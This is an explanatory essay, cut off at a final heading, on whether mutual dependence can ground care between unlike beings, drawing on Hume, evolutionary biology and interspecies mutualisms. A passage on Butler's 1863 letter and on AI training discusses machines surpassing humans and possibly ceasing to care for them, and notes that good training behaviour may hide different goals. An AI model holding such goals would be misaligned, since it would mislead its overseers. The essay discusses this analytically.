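# Mutual dependence and reciprocity as grounds for care between unlike beings

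## What does it mean to say that care rests on dependence and not on likeness?

Mutual dependence is a relation in which each party does worse if the other does worse or leaves. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have proposed it as a basis for care, including care between beings that have little else in common, such as a shepherd and a dog or, perhaps one day, people and machines. The more familiar view is that we care for those who resemble us in body or mind or belong to our group. The disagreement matters most when two beings are very different. A being built quite differently from a person is unlikely to care much about people if concern follows resemblance. That difference is no obstacle if concern follows dependence, but the concern may last only as long as the need.

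The views that care rests on likeness and that it rests on dependence are both at least as old as Plato. In *Lysis*, his dialogue on friendship, Socrates brings up the philosophers who write that like must love like. He allows that they may be half right, since bad men are alike and yet hate each other more the more they meet. He also recalls hearing someone argue that those who are most alike envy each other, so potter quarrels with potter and beggar with beggar (text on Perseus, Tufts University's library of classical works). On this view, the poor man has to befriend the rich man, the weak man the strong, and the sick man the doctor, because he needs their help. The need in these friendships is mainly on one side. The argument gives the sick man a reason to like the doctor, but it gives the doctor no similar reason to like him.

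### Feeling with those who are like us

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume explains how one person comes to feel what another feels, which he calls sympathy. An observer notices signs of a passion in someone's face and talk and forms an idea of it. For Hume, an idea differs from a real feeling only in force and liveliness, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling. The added liveliness comes from the observer's awareness of himself, which is always vivid and spreads to whatever he connects with himself. Resemblance is one such connection. Hume reasons that human beings are so alike in body and mind that anyone who meets a passion in others finds some parallel in himself, and that a shared character, country or language makes sympathy easier still. Nearness, kinship and acquaintance also strengthen it, so his account does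 not rest on likeness alone. Many modern theories of empathy keep the core of this account, holding that seeing another's state evokes the observer's own version of it.

Sympathy in this sense falls short of care, which means concern for another's welfare for its own sake, even if helping brings no return. Someone who catches another's distress may walk away from it. In *Of the object and causes of love and hatred* and the sections that follow it, Hume derives pity from resemblance, since all human creatures are related to us in that way, but he also observes that moderate poverty in others tends to produce contempt. On his account, the onlooker feels goodwill only when a beggar's misery is very great or vividly described. He argues that a weak sense of another's pain is merely unpleasant, while a strong one draws the observer into the whole of that person's fortunes, good and bad. Resemblance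 therefore leads to concern only when it makes the observer feel another's pain strongly.

### Feeling for those whose fortunes are tied to ours

Hume clearly states the rival account in the same pages of the *Treatise*. He imagines two merchants who live in different parts of the world and become partners. When one gains or loses, so does the other, and he holds that love follows "without any farther relation". He also describes two men of the same trade who seek work in a town that can support only one of them, and who come to hate each other.

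The rivals practise the same trade in the same place, and Hume notes that a man's relation to a rival is almost as close as his relation to a partner. Neither likeness nor closeness can therefore explain why the partners love each other and the rivals hate each other. The difference is whether one man's gain helps or harms the other. Self-interest makes a merchant glad when his partner prospers and sorry when his partner suffers, just as sympathy does. Hume thinks these feelings give rise to benevolence, a desire for the other's happiness, whether they began in sympathy or in self-interest. He adds that nobody can do good to others, from whatever motive, without feeling some kindness towards them.

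Hume calls such cases experiments, but they appeal to what his readers would recognise from life, and some of those readers must have known partners who fell out over how to divide the profits. Hume also doesn't say in this passage what happens to the love once the partners close the business.

Two centuries later the psychologist Kurt Lewin made a similar claim about groups. *Kurt Lewin, groups, experiential learning and action research* quotes him on the position of Jews in 1939 as saying that the similarity or dissimilarity of individuals does not make a group. He thought people become a group, psychologically, when they realise that their own fate depends on the fate of the whole. His claim is about belonging, and a person can belong to a group without caring much for its other members.

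Biologists have a version of this idea that extends beyond humans. It relies on natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common over generations, without anyone intending it. In *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, Lee, Hare and Blossey (2024) use the term fitness interdependence for the degree to which organisms raise or lower each other's success in passing on their genes. The theory they work from predicts that people will care most about the species whose success most helps their own, and feel antipathy towards those whose success most harms it.

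Lee and colleagues give an example in which the dependence and resemblance accounts predict different things. A large predator that kills cattle also kills the animals that eat crops. It is equally unlike the cattle farmer and the crop farmer, so resemblance gives no reason to expect one to care about it more than the other. The dependence account predicts more moral concern from the crop farmer, who benefits from its hunting. No study had tested the theory's predictions when Lee and colleagues wrote. They developed two questionnaires with 651 adults in the United States to measure a person's sense of shared fate with a species separately from moral concern for it.

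Hume's merchants and the biologists' farmers also differ in how dependence leads to care. Hume describes a change in one man's feelings during one partnership. The evolutionary theory explains why a disposition to care might have spread among people whose ancestors benefited from it. A creature that inherited this disposition could care about beings it does not need at all, which Hume's account of interest gives no reason to expect.

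### A farmer and her dog

Animal behavior offers evidence for both accounts. In *Of the love and hatred of animals*, Hume remarks that a dog naturally loves a man above its own species, and that anyone who feeds and cherishes an animal quickly wins its affection. He also describes an ox in a park with horses, which will keep the horses company but leaves them for other oxen whenever it can.

Suppose a hill farmer feeds a collie that gathers her sheep and brings them down the hill. This is cooperation, which means behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. Cooperation doesn't require a mind, so a flower that feeds a bee cooperates too. The farmer and the dog are also mutually dependent. She would lose sheep on the hill without the dog, the dog would go hungry without her, and if either falls ill the other is worse off.

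After ten years the dog goes deaf and stops working. It needs the farmer as much as before, but she no longer needs it, so the dependence has become one-way. Hume held that creatures much weaker than ourselves can claim gentle treatment from us but not justice.

Reciprocity is helping that is conditional on help received or expected. The farmer reciprocates if she feeds the dog because it works and would stop feeding it if it refused to work. Reciprocity concerns what each party would do if the other stopped helping, whereas mutual dependence concerns how each would fare without the other. Neighbours who lend each other ladders reciprocate, even if either could buy one. The farmer may depend completely on her dog without reciprocating, if she would go on feeding it through a winter in which it did no work.

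It is easiest to tell whether the farmer cares for the dog after it has gone deaf. If she keeps feeding it and paying the vet, that is evidence of care but not proof, because she may be acting from habit, or because her neighbours would think badly of her for having an old dog put down. To tell care from cooperation, an observer has to find a case in which the helper gets nothing in return, and returns can be hard to see.

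### Three claims that can come apart

Anyone who argues that dependence can ground lasting care has to show that dependence produces cooperation, that cooperation becomes care, and that care outlasts the dependence. None of these claims follows from the one before it, and even the first is not always true, since a tick depends on a dog for its next meal and gives the dog nothing.

Dependence may produce cooperation that never becomes care. Imagine a farmer who treats her dog as she treats her quad bike. She feeds the dog well, takes it to the vet promptly when it limps, and replaces it the week it can no longer run. For ten years she behaves just as a devoted owner would, because whatever is good for the dog is good for the farm. An observer therefore cannot tell from good treatment alone whether one party cares about the other while the dependence lasts.

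Cooperation may also become care that fades when the dependence ends. This is consistent with defining care as concern that would survive the loss of any return, because the definition is about what the concern aims at, not what keeps it going. Colleagues who have relied on each other for years may become real friends, and one may help the other through an illness with no thought of repayment. Two years after one of them changes jobs, they may hardly think of each other. Their friendship was sincere, but working together every day sustained it. Similarly, a farmer might sit up all night with a dying dog that will never work again, then sell her flock, move to town, and find after some years that she no longer feels much for dogs.

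Care can also exist without dependence. Hume imagines seeing a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses. He would run to help at once, and he explains this by sympathy alone. So even if all three claims are true, dependence is only one source of care, and some of people's concern for those they need may come from likeness or long acquaintance.

### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler extended the argument from dependence to machines in 1863, in a letter published under the pen name Cellarius. It appeared on 13 June in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Butler later developed its ideas in the novel *Erewhon*. Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, a web page on the letter, calls it the first text he knows of to suggest that people are working on their own evolutionary successors.

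Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by its usefulness to people much as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. People give machines more power and more capacity for self-regulation every day, and Butler expects that over the ages we will become the inferior race. Machines will surpass us in power and self-control, and will feel neither jealousy nor avarice. Humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expects that they will survive, may even improve, and will probably live better in domestication than in their present wild state.

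Butler writes that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and he expects that "the machines will treat us kindly" too, because they depend on us for their existence as we depend on the lower animals. Machines cannot eat us, but they will need us to bring their young into the world, feed them, repair them and turn their dead into new machines. He argues that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if humans died out.

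It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this, since he jokes about courtship between steam engines and closes by calling for the destruction of every machine. Taken literally, though, the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. People depend on sheep as a kind, and this has never protected any particular sheep. Machines that needed humanity in the same way would have reason to preserve the species but could still treat individual people very badly. The kindness Butler describes is giving animals whatever experience shows to be best for them, and a sensible owner would do the same out of self-interest. His livestock example is evidence that dependence produces cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the owner cares.

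He is more careful about how long the arrangement would last. Machines depend on people for the continuance of their species, he writes, "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and he thinks this may eventually happen because it is in man's interest. He gives no reason to think the machines would stay kind once they no longer needed people, unless he means the good character he has already granted them to be the reason. A being without jealousy or avarice has fewer motives to harm people, but it still needs a motive to look after them.

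Butler's machines develop because people choose which ones to build. Present-day AI systems acquire their behaviour through training. A language model is a program that uses adjustable numbers, often billions of them, to compute how likely each possible next word is in a text. Training runs the model on an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers, which makes it usable as an assistant.

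In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score for how well it did, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the score may come from people who compare its answers, a second model that imitates their judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what is good for people. Good behaviour in training does not establish alignment, because the people scoring the system see what it does, and different goals could produce the same behaviour. Similarly, ten years of good feeding do not establish that a farmer loves her dog. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test Butler's conjecture in a mathematical model and give it "a more conditional answer". They use "alignment" more narrowly, for AI systems that serve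 people with some of the resources they could have spent on copying themselves.

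## How can it pay to help a being unlike oneself?

Butler assumed that machines would look after the people they needed. Evolutionary biologists have worked out when need gives one creature a reason to help another. They write b for the benefit to the recipient and c for the cost to the helper, both measured in the same unit, such as surviving offspring. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) begins with strangers who meet at random and seek only their own gain. None of them helps, even if b is far larger than c, because the helper bears the whole cost and someone else gets the whole benefit. Helping can spread only if enough of the benefit returns to the helper or to the helper's genes.

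### Kinship, repayment and stake

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how the benefit of helping can return to the helper through shared genes. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024) explain in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* that, under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when rb > c. Here r is relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a given variant of a gene, minus the chance for any two members of the population. If a gene makes its bearer help a sister, the bearer has c fewer offspring and the sister has b more. The sister's extra offspring carry extra copies of the gene in proportion to r.

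Suppose that c = 1 and b = 4, so r has to exceed 0.25. Helping a full sibling (r = 0.5) gives a benefit, weighted by relatedness, of 2, which exceeds the cost of 1. Helping a first cousin (r = 0.125) gives only 0.5, so selection doesn't favour it. The costs and benefits matter as much as the kinship. Stewart and colleagues mention long-tailed tits, which help at relatives' nests only when their own breeding has failed and they have little to lose. *Megaponera* ants don't help nestmates that are too old or too badly injured.

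A farmer and her collie are not kin, so neither has a reason under Hamilton's rule to help the other, but repayment might give them one. Robert Trivers (1971) and Robert Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) developed the theory of direct reciprocity. As Tooby and Cosmides (1996) summarise it in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, a sacrifice can benefit the one who makes it if it causes the recipient to return the favour later, as long as those who reciprocate can detect those who don't and stop dealing with them.

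Whether you gain more by helping a partner or by cheating depends on how likely you are to meet again. Suppose the partner goes on helping for as long as you do, and let w be the chance, after each meeting, of another. If you always help, you gain b − c at every meeting, which adds up on average to (b − c)/(1 − w). If you accept the partner's help once and give nothing, you gain b and the partner then stops helping. Helping therefore gains you more whenever w > c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, as before, w must exceed 0.25. At w = 0.5, you gain 6 by helping and 4 by cheating. At w = 0.1, you gain about 3.3 by helping and 4 by cheating. Each partner has to recognise the other and remember what it did, but the two need not be alike.

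Reciprocity is hard to start. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a lone reciprocator among cheats loses something by helping each new partner and gets nothing back, so it does worse than its neighbours until there are enough other reciprocators for it to meet. They suggest that exchange can start more easily from things an animal does for its own sake, since many of these happen to help others. Someone who knows the way back to camp loses little by letting a lost companion follow, and the companion needs to offer only a small reward to make this more likely next time. But the guide has to understand which of her actions helped, or she won't know what to repeat. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that the need for this understanding, more than the loss from helping, keeps exchange rare in nature. If so, exchange should be especially hard between species that understand each other poorly.

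Carter (2014) argues in *The reciprocity controversy* that the original idea of reciprocity was broader than the one biologists usually test. Most studies have looked for tit-for-tat, in which an animal cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, but an animal may return favours without following this strategy.

A third way for helpers to benefit is through their stake in the recipient, the share of the recipient's gain or loss that comes back to them. This requires no repayment or record of favours. Gilbert Roberts (2005) set out the rule that helping benefits the helper when kb > c, where k is the helper's stake, b is the recipient's gain and c is what the helper gives up. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues explain in *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) that if A does anything that benefits B, however incidentally, B has an interest in keeping A alive and well. A need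 not return the help or even know that B exists. For example, an animal that escapes predators because of a neighbour's alarm calls has a stake in that neighbour.

If helping takes c = 1 from the helper and gives the partner b = 4, the helper gains only when its stake in the partner, k, exceeds 0.25. A creature with a stake of 0.3 in an unrelated partner gives up 1 and gets back 1.2, so it gains 0.2 by helping, although it would lose by helping a first cousin. It gains this even if nobody else in the population helps anyone, so this kind of helping can start from a single individual.

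Biologists have arrived at this idea several times, and Barclay and colleagues list eight names for it. One is fitness interdependence, which Lee and colleagues used for people's ties to other species. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the concept may unify cases that kinship and reciprocity explain poorly, such as mates, comrades in arms and people who pool their risks.

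Hamilton's rule is the case of kb > c in which shared genes create the stake, but a stake can behave differently from relatedness. Stewart and colleagues note that it changes with time and circumstance and can be negative. Two footballers who play for the same club but different countries gain from each other's success in club matches and lose from it when their countries play each other. People also misjudge their stakes, because the effects of helping someone may take years to reach them.

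Stewart and colleagues add that a helper with a genetic stake in the recipient benefits when the recipient reproduces, while a helper who merely depends on the recipient benefits when the recipient can keep doing what is useful to the helper. On this account, the farmer gains if her collie stays fit to work, but not from whatever else might make the collie's life go well.

The three routes can also reinforce one another. *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner* (2020) presents two mathematical models in which partners exchange favours and can also help keep each other alive. Exchange gives each a stake in the other's survival, so each may help in ways the other can never repay or will never know about. For example, if w = 0.9 and each meeting is worth b − c = 3, the rest of the relationship is worth 27 on average. Saving the partner's life in secret is then worthwhile if the helper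 loses less than 27 by doing so and nobody could take the partner's place.

### When someone else can do the partner's job

A helper's stake in a partner depends on what the helper would lose without that partner, so it can shrink when someone else offers the same thing, whereas two sisters remain just as closely related when another sister is born. Suppose that k is 0.3 because nobody else supplies what the partner does, and then a newcomer arrives who could supply two-thirds of it. The helper would now lose only a third as much without the partner, so k falls to 0.1, kb falls to 0.4, and helping leaves the helper worse off. The same would be true if newcomers could supply only slightly more than a sixth of what the partner gives, because k would then drop below 0.25. This can happen even when the partner works as hard and needs help as much as before.

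Tooby and Cosmides call a related difficulty the banker's paradox. Bankers prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because those who need it most are the least likely to repay. Tooby and Cosmides argue that our hunter-gatherer ancestors were likewise the worst investments when illness or injury made help a matter of life and death. Holding out a branch to a drowning person is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and fully restores them. Months of nursing for someone who may die anyway are a much poorer investment.

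Tooby and Cosmides's solution is to become hard to replace. Suppose X has two partners, Y and Z. Z provides more, but others could provide the same, while nobody else nearby can do what Y does. If both get into trouble, X may do better to rescue Y and abandon Z. They infer that selection would have led people to want others to value them as individuals, to cultivate skills their companions lack, and to resent newcomers who offer the same thing. This fits much of ordinary social life, but they knew of no experiments on these traits specifically, and people might want to stand out for other reasons, such as attracting a mate.

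Being irreplaceable matters because creatures can often choose their partners. Tooby and Cosmides observe that a person has time for only a few close friends, so befriending one person means neglecting another. Friends stay attentive because either might leave for someone better. Leaving is a form of sanction, a loss that one partner imposes on another for failing to help. De Dreu and colleagues describe how gossip extends this pressure beyond pairs, since people seek out partners with a reputation for cooperating.

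Being able to choose other partners protects a creature from a bad partner, but it also lowers its stake in a good one. Having many potential partners should therefore encourage healthy creatures to behave well, but leave sick ones at risk of being abandoned.

A stake can also grow through feedback. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a maiden aunt whose genes can survive only through you. She would sacrifice almost anything for you, which makes her unusually valuable to you, so you acquire a stake in her. Your stake may then increase hers. They think such a loop could turn a slight initial attachment into a very strong one. The amount of growth depends on how strongly each person responds to the other. If each person's stake rises by half of the other's latest rise, an initial increase of 0.1 in one person's stake grows to a total of about 0.13. The stakes keep growing without limit only if each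 rise produces a further rise at least as large.

### Helping as a signal of one's stake

In good times a committed friend and a fair-weather friend behave much alike. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this is why people remember so vividly who helped them when they were in trouble. Barclay and colleagues model how someone might show a stake in another's welfare before trouble comes. In their model, a sender first decides whether to make a sacrifice to help a receiver. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender, who can honor or betray that trust.

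Suppose that if the receiver doesn't trust the sender, both get 0. If the sender honors the receiver's trust, both get 1. If the sender betrays it, the sender gets 1.5 and the receiver loses 1. A sender with a stake of k in the receiver also gets k times the receiver's payoff. Honoring trust then gives the sender 1 + k and betraying it gives 1.5 − k, so the sender honors trust only if k is above 0.25.

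Now suppose the sender can first offer a gift that takes 2.4 from the sender and is worth 4 to the receiver. A sender with a stake of 0.3 who gives and then honors the trust gets 1 + 0.3 × (4 + 1) = 2.5, slightly more than the 2.4 given up. A sender with a stake of 0.2 who gives and then betrays gets 1.5 + 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 2.1, which is less than 2.4. Only the sender with the larger stake gives, so the receiver can safely trust anyone who does. Without the prospect of trust, even the sender with the larger stake would keep the gift, because giving it would return only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The chance to earn trust therefore leads creatures to help more than their stake alone would justify.

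Barclay and colleagues had in mind the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, when they developed the model. Martu women hunt small animals and share the meat at a common hearth, and the best hunters give away the largest proportion of their catch without getting more meat in return. The women say they gain friendship and *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group. The more generous women also tend to hunt together. This fits the idea that sharing signals dependence on the group, but generosity also brings the women status, and this case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

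Help that requires a sacrifice is also weak evidence of kindness in the model. A gift can work as a signal even if it is useless to the receiver, because an untrustworthy sender wouldn't make the same sacrifice. Under some payoffs, even a sender who is slightly hostile to the receiver will help.

### Did human cooperation begin with need?

Humans cooperate with non-relatives far more than other apes do. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) uses Roberts's rule to explain why. Its interdependence hypothesis starts from the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone or bring down a stag together. The stag is worth more to both, but to get it each must let the hare go and rely on the other to do the same.

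In the first step of the hypothesis, early humans came to depend on foraging together, perhaps by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting. Anyone who needed a partner's help to eat well benefited when possible partners stayed healthy, even between hunts. Helpers gained from their partners' later collaboration, and the partners lost nothing by collaborating because both sides benefited. People also preferred partners who shared the food and coordinated well, so those traits spread.

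Tomasello and colleagues support this hypothesis with experiments on chimpanzees and young children. In one, two chimpanzees had to pull on both ends of a rope to bring in a platform of food. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles. When it was in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Pairs of three-year-old children readily worked together in both conditions. In another, three-year-olds shared food more equally when they had worked together for it than when they had worked side by side or not at all. Working together made no difference to how chimpanzees shared. The results show that children treat joint work differently than chimpanzees do, as the hypothesis predicts, but they can't show that foraging produced the difference. Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative.

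The second step came when groups grew larger and competed with one another. People then depended on many others whom they didn't know personally, and they developed shared conventions, norms and institutions. They could recognise members of their own group because they talked, cooked and fished in the same way. In the dependence account, likeness matters here as a clue to who one's partners are. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, also suggest that people use group membership to judge how far their fortunes are tied to another's. A useful partner from outside the group would lack these signs of membership, however much the group needed it.

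In commentaries published with the paper, Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, and the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes both doubted that chimpanzee hunting is a stag hunt, because a chimpanzee that chases a monkey gives up very little when the fruit will still be there afterwards. Tomasello and colleagues replied that the stag hunt is a metaphor, and that a hunter may give up energy, safety or time.

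Hawkes also favoured a different origin, citing Sarah Hrdy's hypothesis that human mothers came to rely on helpers to raise their children, so infants had to win the commitment of several adults. Children are eager for joint activity long before they can forage, which fits Hrdy's account well. Tomasello and colleagues answered that a trait can appear in childhood even if it evolved because of its use in adults. They added that marmosets and their relatives also share infant care but don't develop human-like joint goals. Hrdy's account still rests on dependence, but much of it is one-sided, since helpless infants need adults who could have spent their effort elsewhere.

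The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepted the core of the hypothesis but thought it made cheating look too easy to control. Even in a small hunting party, each member would prefer not to be the one closest to the leopard. A party with more members than it needs is more likely to succeed, but it gives each of them more chance to hang back. His point applies to stakes in general. A helper with k = 0.3 gains 0.2 by providing the help itself, but would gain 1.2 if someone else provided it. Tomasello and colleagues concede that free riding remains a problem, and note that relatives face it too, because each would rather another relative helped. They think the benefits of working together outweighed this problem in the earliest small groups.

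### What the rule leaves out

None of this explains what the helper wants. De Dreu and colleagues distinguish the motive for an act from the reason that motive evolved. When experimenters give people money and let them share it with an anonymous stranger who can't return the favour, people give away 28 per cent on average, and 63 per cent give something. Concern for others would explain the gifts, but not how such concern spread among creatures that compete to leave offspring. The rule kb > c can explain why helping spreads, but not the helper's motive, since it fits a devoted owner and the farmer who treats her dog like a quad bike equally well.

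Barclay and colleagues expect a creature to feel more warmth towards those in whom it has a stake, though they add that these feelings don't match the stake perfectly. Their expectation is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the inequality.

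## What keeps partners of different species helping each other, and what ends it?

A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Kinship can't explain why the partners help each other, since they belong to different species, and many of them have no memory to keep track of favours. Some mutualisms have nonetheless lasted for hundreds of millions of years, while others have broken down recently enough for people to see why.

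### Soybeans and the bacteria in their roots

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but in a form that plants can't use. Soil bacteria called rhizobia can fix this nitrogen, meaning they convert it into a usable form. They live in small swellings, or nodules, on the roots of legumes such as peas, beans and soybeans. The plant supplies them with sugars and gets nitrogen in return.

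The exchange is vulnerable because a strain that stopped fixing nitrogen would save a lot of energy and should grow faster (Blackman, *Rooting out the cheats*). Biologists call such a strain a cheat, although bacteria intend nothing. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, note that several strains can infect one plant at once, which creates a potential tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten strains share a plant equally, and one gives up 1 unit of growth to fix nitrogen worth 4 units to the ten combined. It gets back only 0.4 units, and its competitors get the other 3.6. Each strain would therefore do better to fix nothing and live on what the others supply.

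The plant could prevent this by supplying less to nodules that give it no nitrogen. *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) tested whether soybeans do this. The researchers took a strain that normally cooperates and replaced the air around it with argon and oxygen, so the bacteria could still breathe but had no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system and to single nodules. The smaller scales matter because a plant that gets no nitrogen may be too starved to feed any bacteria well, whereas a plant with half its roots in ordinary air still has a supply. The bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced about half as successfully as those that fixed it. The plant seemed to be letting less oxygen into their nodules.

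Halving a cheat's success can outweigh what it saves by not fixing nitrogen, even if it saves a lot. Suppose a cheat would leave 100 descendants on a plant that ignored cheating, but leaves only 50 on a plant that punishes it. A strain that fixes nitrogen does better than the cheat if it leaves more than 50, so it can give up as much as half of its potential growth to help the plant.

*Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, presents a model in which a plant benefits from imposing sanctions on its partners, because it can put more of its resources where they bring a better return. The severity of sanctions also varies with how much nitrogen the partners provide. Kiers (2006) adjusted the nitrogen so that rhizobia fixed about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of what they could, and found that the bacteria did better the more they fixed. Sanctions became more severe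 when the plants also received nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots absorb directly. A plant with another source of nitrogen loses less by cutting off a poor supplier.

Soybeans and bacteria have nothing that could feel concern, so none of this is care. The argon experiment also shows that the sanction depends little on why help has stopped. The bacteria could still fix nitrogen but had none to fix, and they fared badly anyway. A farmer who cares about her collie can tell whether it has gone deaf or is refusing to work, but a soybean has no comparable way to tell whether a partner is unable to help or just isn't helping.

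### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

A nodule holds its bacteria in one place, where the plant can control what reaches them, but wild animals that work with people can leave. The greater honeyguide, a small brown African bird, eats beeswax and often knows where wild bees are nesting, but the nests are hard to reach and the bees sting. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, if they can find it. The bird chatters to get their attention and flies from tree to tree towards the nest. The people take the honey and the bird eats the wax they leave. According to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), a Portuguese missionary described this partnership in what is now Mozambique more than four centuries ago.

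People signal to the birds as well. Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) played recordings of this call on experimental honey-hunts and compared it with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the chance of being led by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of finding a nest that way from 17 to 54 per cent. The birds apparently take the call as a sign that someone is ready to open a nest. *When wax wanes* reports that people's harvests are the birds' main source of wax in that area, so they have much to gain.

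Hunters could keep all the wax, but many believe the bird would punish them for it. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 77 people who had followed honeyguides there. All of them said they rewarded the bird, and 79 per cent said an unrewarded bird would retaliate, usually by leading someone to a snake or another dangerous animal.

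Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, doubt that honeyguides punish hunters who leave them no wax. On 4 of 108 hunts in Mozambique in 2018, a bird led the party to something other than bees, three times a snake and once a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate). This was no more common where hunters had recently left a nest unopened and the birds had gone without wax. But the comparison covered only eleven hunts, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the same birds were involved, so it could easily have missed a real effect. They argue more persuasively that punishment would work only if a bird recognised a stingy hunter and met him again, whereas each hunter ranges over more than 800 square kilometres and deals with many birds. In some parts of Africa, hunters deliberately withhold wax so that the bird stays hungry and shows them another nest, and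 there is no evidence that honeyguides there cooperate less.

Honeyguides therefore seem unable to punish uncooperative partners the way soybeans punish their bacteria. They may not need to, because a hunter who opens a nest for honey often exposes some wax anyway. The belief that honeyguides retaliate against hunters who don't reward them may also protect them, even if it is false. Two of the hunters in Eswatini suspected it was a cautionary tale meant to make sure boys reward the bird.

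It is harder to tell whether the birds care about people. The Yao believe that a bird that leads them to a snake is warning them, which would be help that earns the bird no wax. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues reasoned that warnings should follow hunts on which people had rewarded the bird, and found no such pattern. But this tests for repayment, and a bird that cared about people would presumably also warn those who hadn't rewarded it. Stronger evidence against warnings is that honeyguides led the researchers past elephants, buffalo and lions without stopping, and that the dead galago was no danger to anyone. The researchers think the likeliest explanation is that a bird sometimes remembers where it came across an animal and mistakes the place for the site of a nest. Nothing they saw suggests that honeyguides help people for any reason except wax, although four cases are too few to rule out other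 reasons.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues let the hunters give more than one reason for rewarding the bird. More than half wanted it to guide them again, 45 per cent wanted to return its help, and 30 per cent wanted to avoid dangerous animals. To help the bird get wax it couldn't reach by itself was a reason for 32 per cent, and two hunters said people should leave wax whether or not a honeyguide had led them to the nest. These last two answers come closest to care of anything in the partnership, because they concern the bird's needs rather than the hunter's gain. But they are self-reported, and most of the same people expected trouble if they gave nothing.

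### Dolphins and net fishers

In Laguna, a town on a lagoon in southern Brazil, fishers have worked with wild bottlenose dolphins for over a century. The fishers stand near the shore and throw nets over schools of mullet. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* reports that the fishers, who can catch a whole school, can't see it in the murky water. The dolphins can find the mullet but struggle to seize single fish from a fast, tightly coordinated school. They drive the mullet towards the line of fishers and then make a distinctive movement, often a sudden deep dive. The fishers throw their nets when they see this movement.

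Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked fishers and dolphins with drones, sonar, underwater microphones and GPS wristbands. When dolphins were present, the odds of a throw catching any mullet were about 17 times as high. That estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval from under 4 to over 300), but even the lower end is a large gain. Fishers and dolphins coordinated their timing well in less than half of their encounters, but those encounters produced 86 per cent of the fish.

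The dolphins' gains are harder to measure. After a well-timed throw, they stayed under for longer and made more of the rapid clicks dolphins make as they close in on prey, and sonar images showed them pulling fish out of the nets. Over twelve years, dolphins that worked with the fishers had a survival rate about 13 per cent higher than those that didn't. Cantor and colleagues attribute much of this difference to cooperative dolphins staying near the net-throwers and away from illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon. Dolphins that didn't cooperate were 3.3 times as likely to be killed by those nets. The 65 dolphins in the comparison were not randomly assigned to cooperate or not, so healthier or more cautious ones may have been more likely to join in.

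Neither the fishers nor the dolphins seem to need sanctions to stop the other from cheating. Fishers threw their nets without a signal in about a third of the recorded encounters, but most of the catch came from throws that followed one, and the dolphins hunted less actively after badly timed throws. Both benefit from the same well-timed throw, so neither has much to gain by cheating. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* suggests that when fish are scarce, the relationship could shift towards one in which only one side benefits, or one steals from the other.

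It is unclear whether either side cares about the other. The dolphins' better survival is largely a side effect of where the fishing happens, so it is not evidence that the fishers care about them. The fishers recognise individual dolphins, and they value the tradition and the sense of belonging it brings. To find out whether they care about the dolphins, researchers would need to know what they would do for one that no longer brought them fish. The dolphins' feelings about the fishers are even harder to study.

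Cantor and colleagues found that the partnership between dolphins and fishers is in decline. Mullet are becoming scarcer, and dolphins and fishers work together less often in years with fewer fish. In their simulations, a collapse in the mullet ended the cooperation within 40 to 60 years unless fishers had incentives to continue and illegal nets were also removed. Without the partnership, the dolphins would lose its benefits, spend more time among nets that drown them, and compete with the fishers for the remaining fish.

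### How partnerships end

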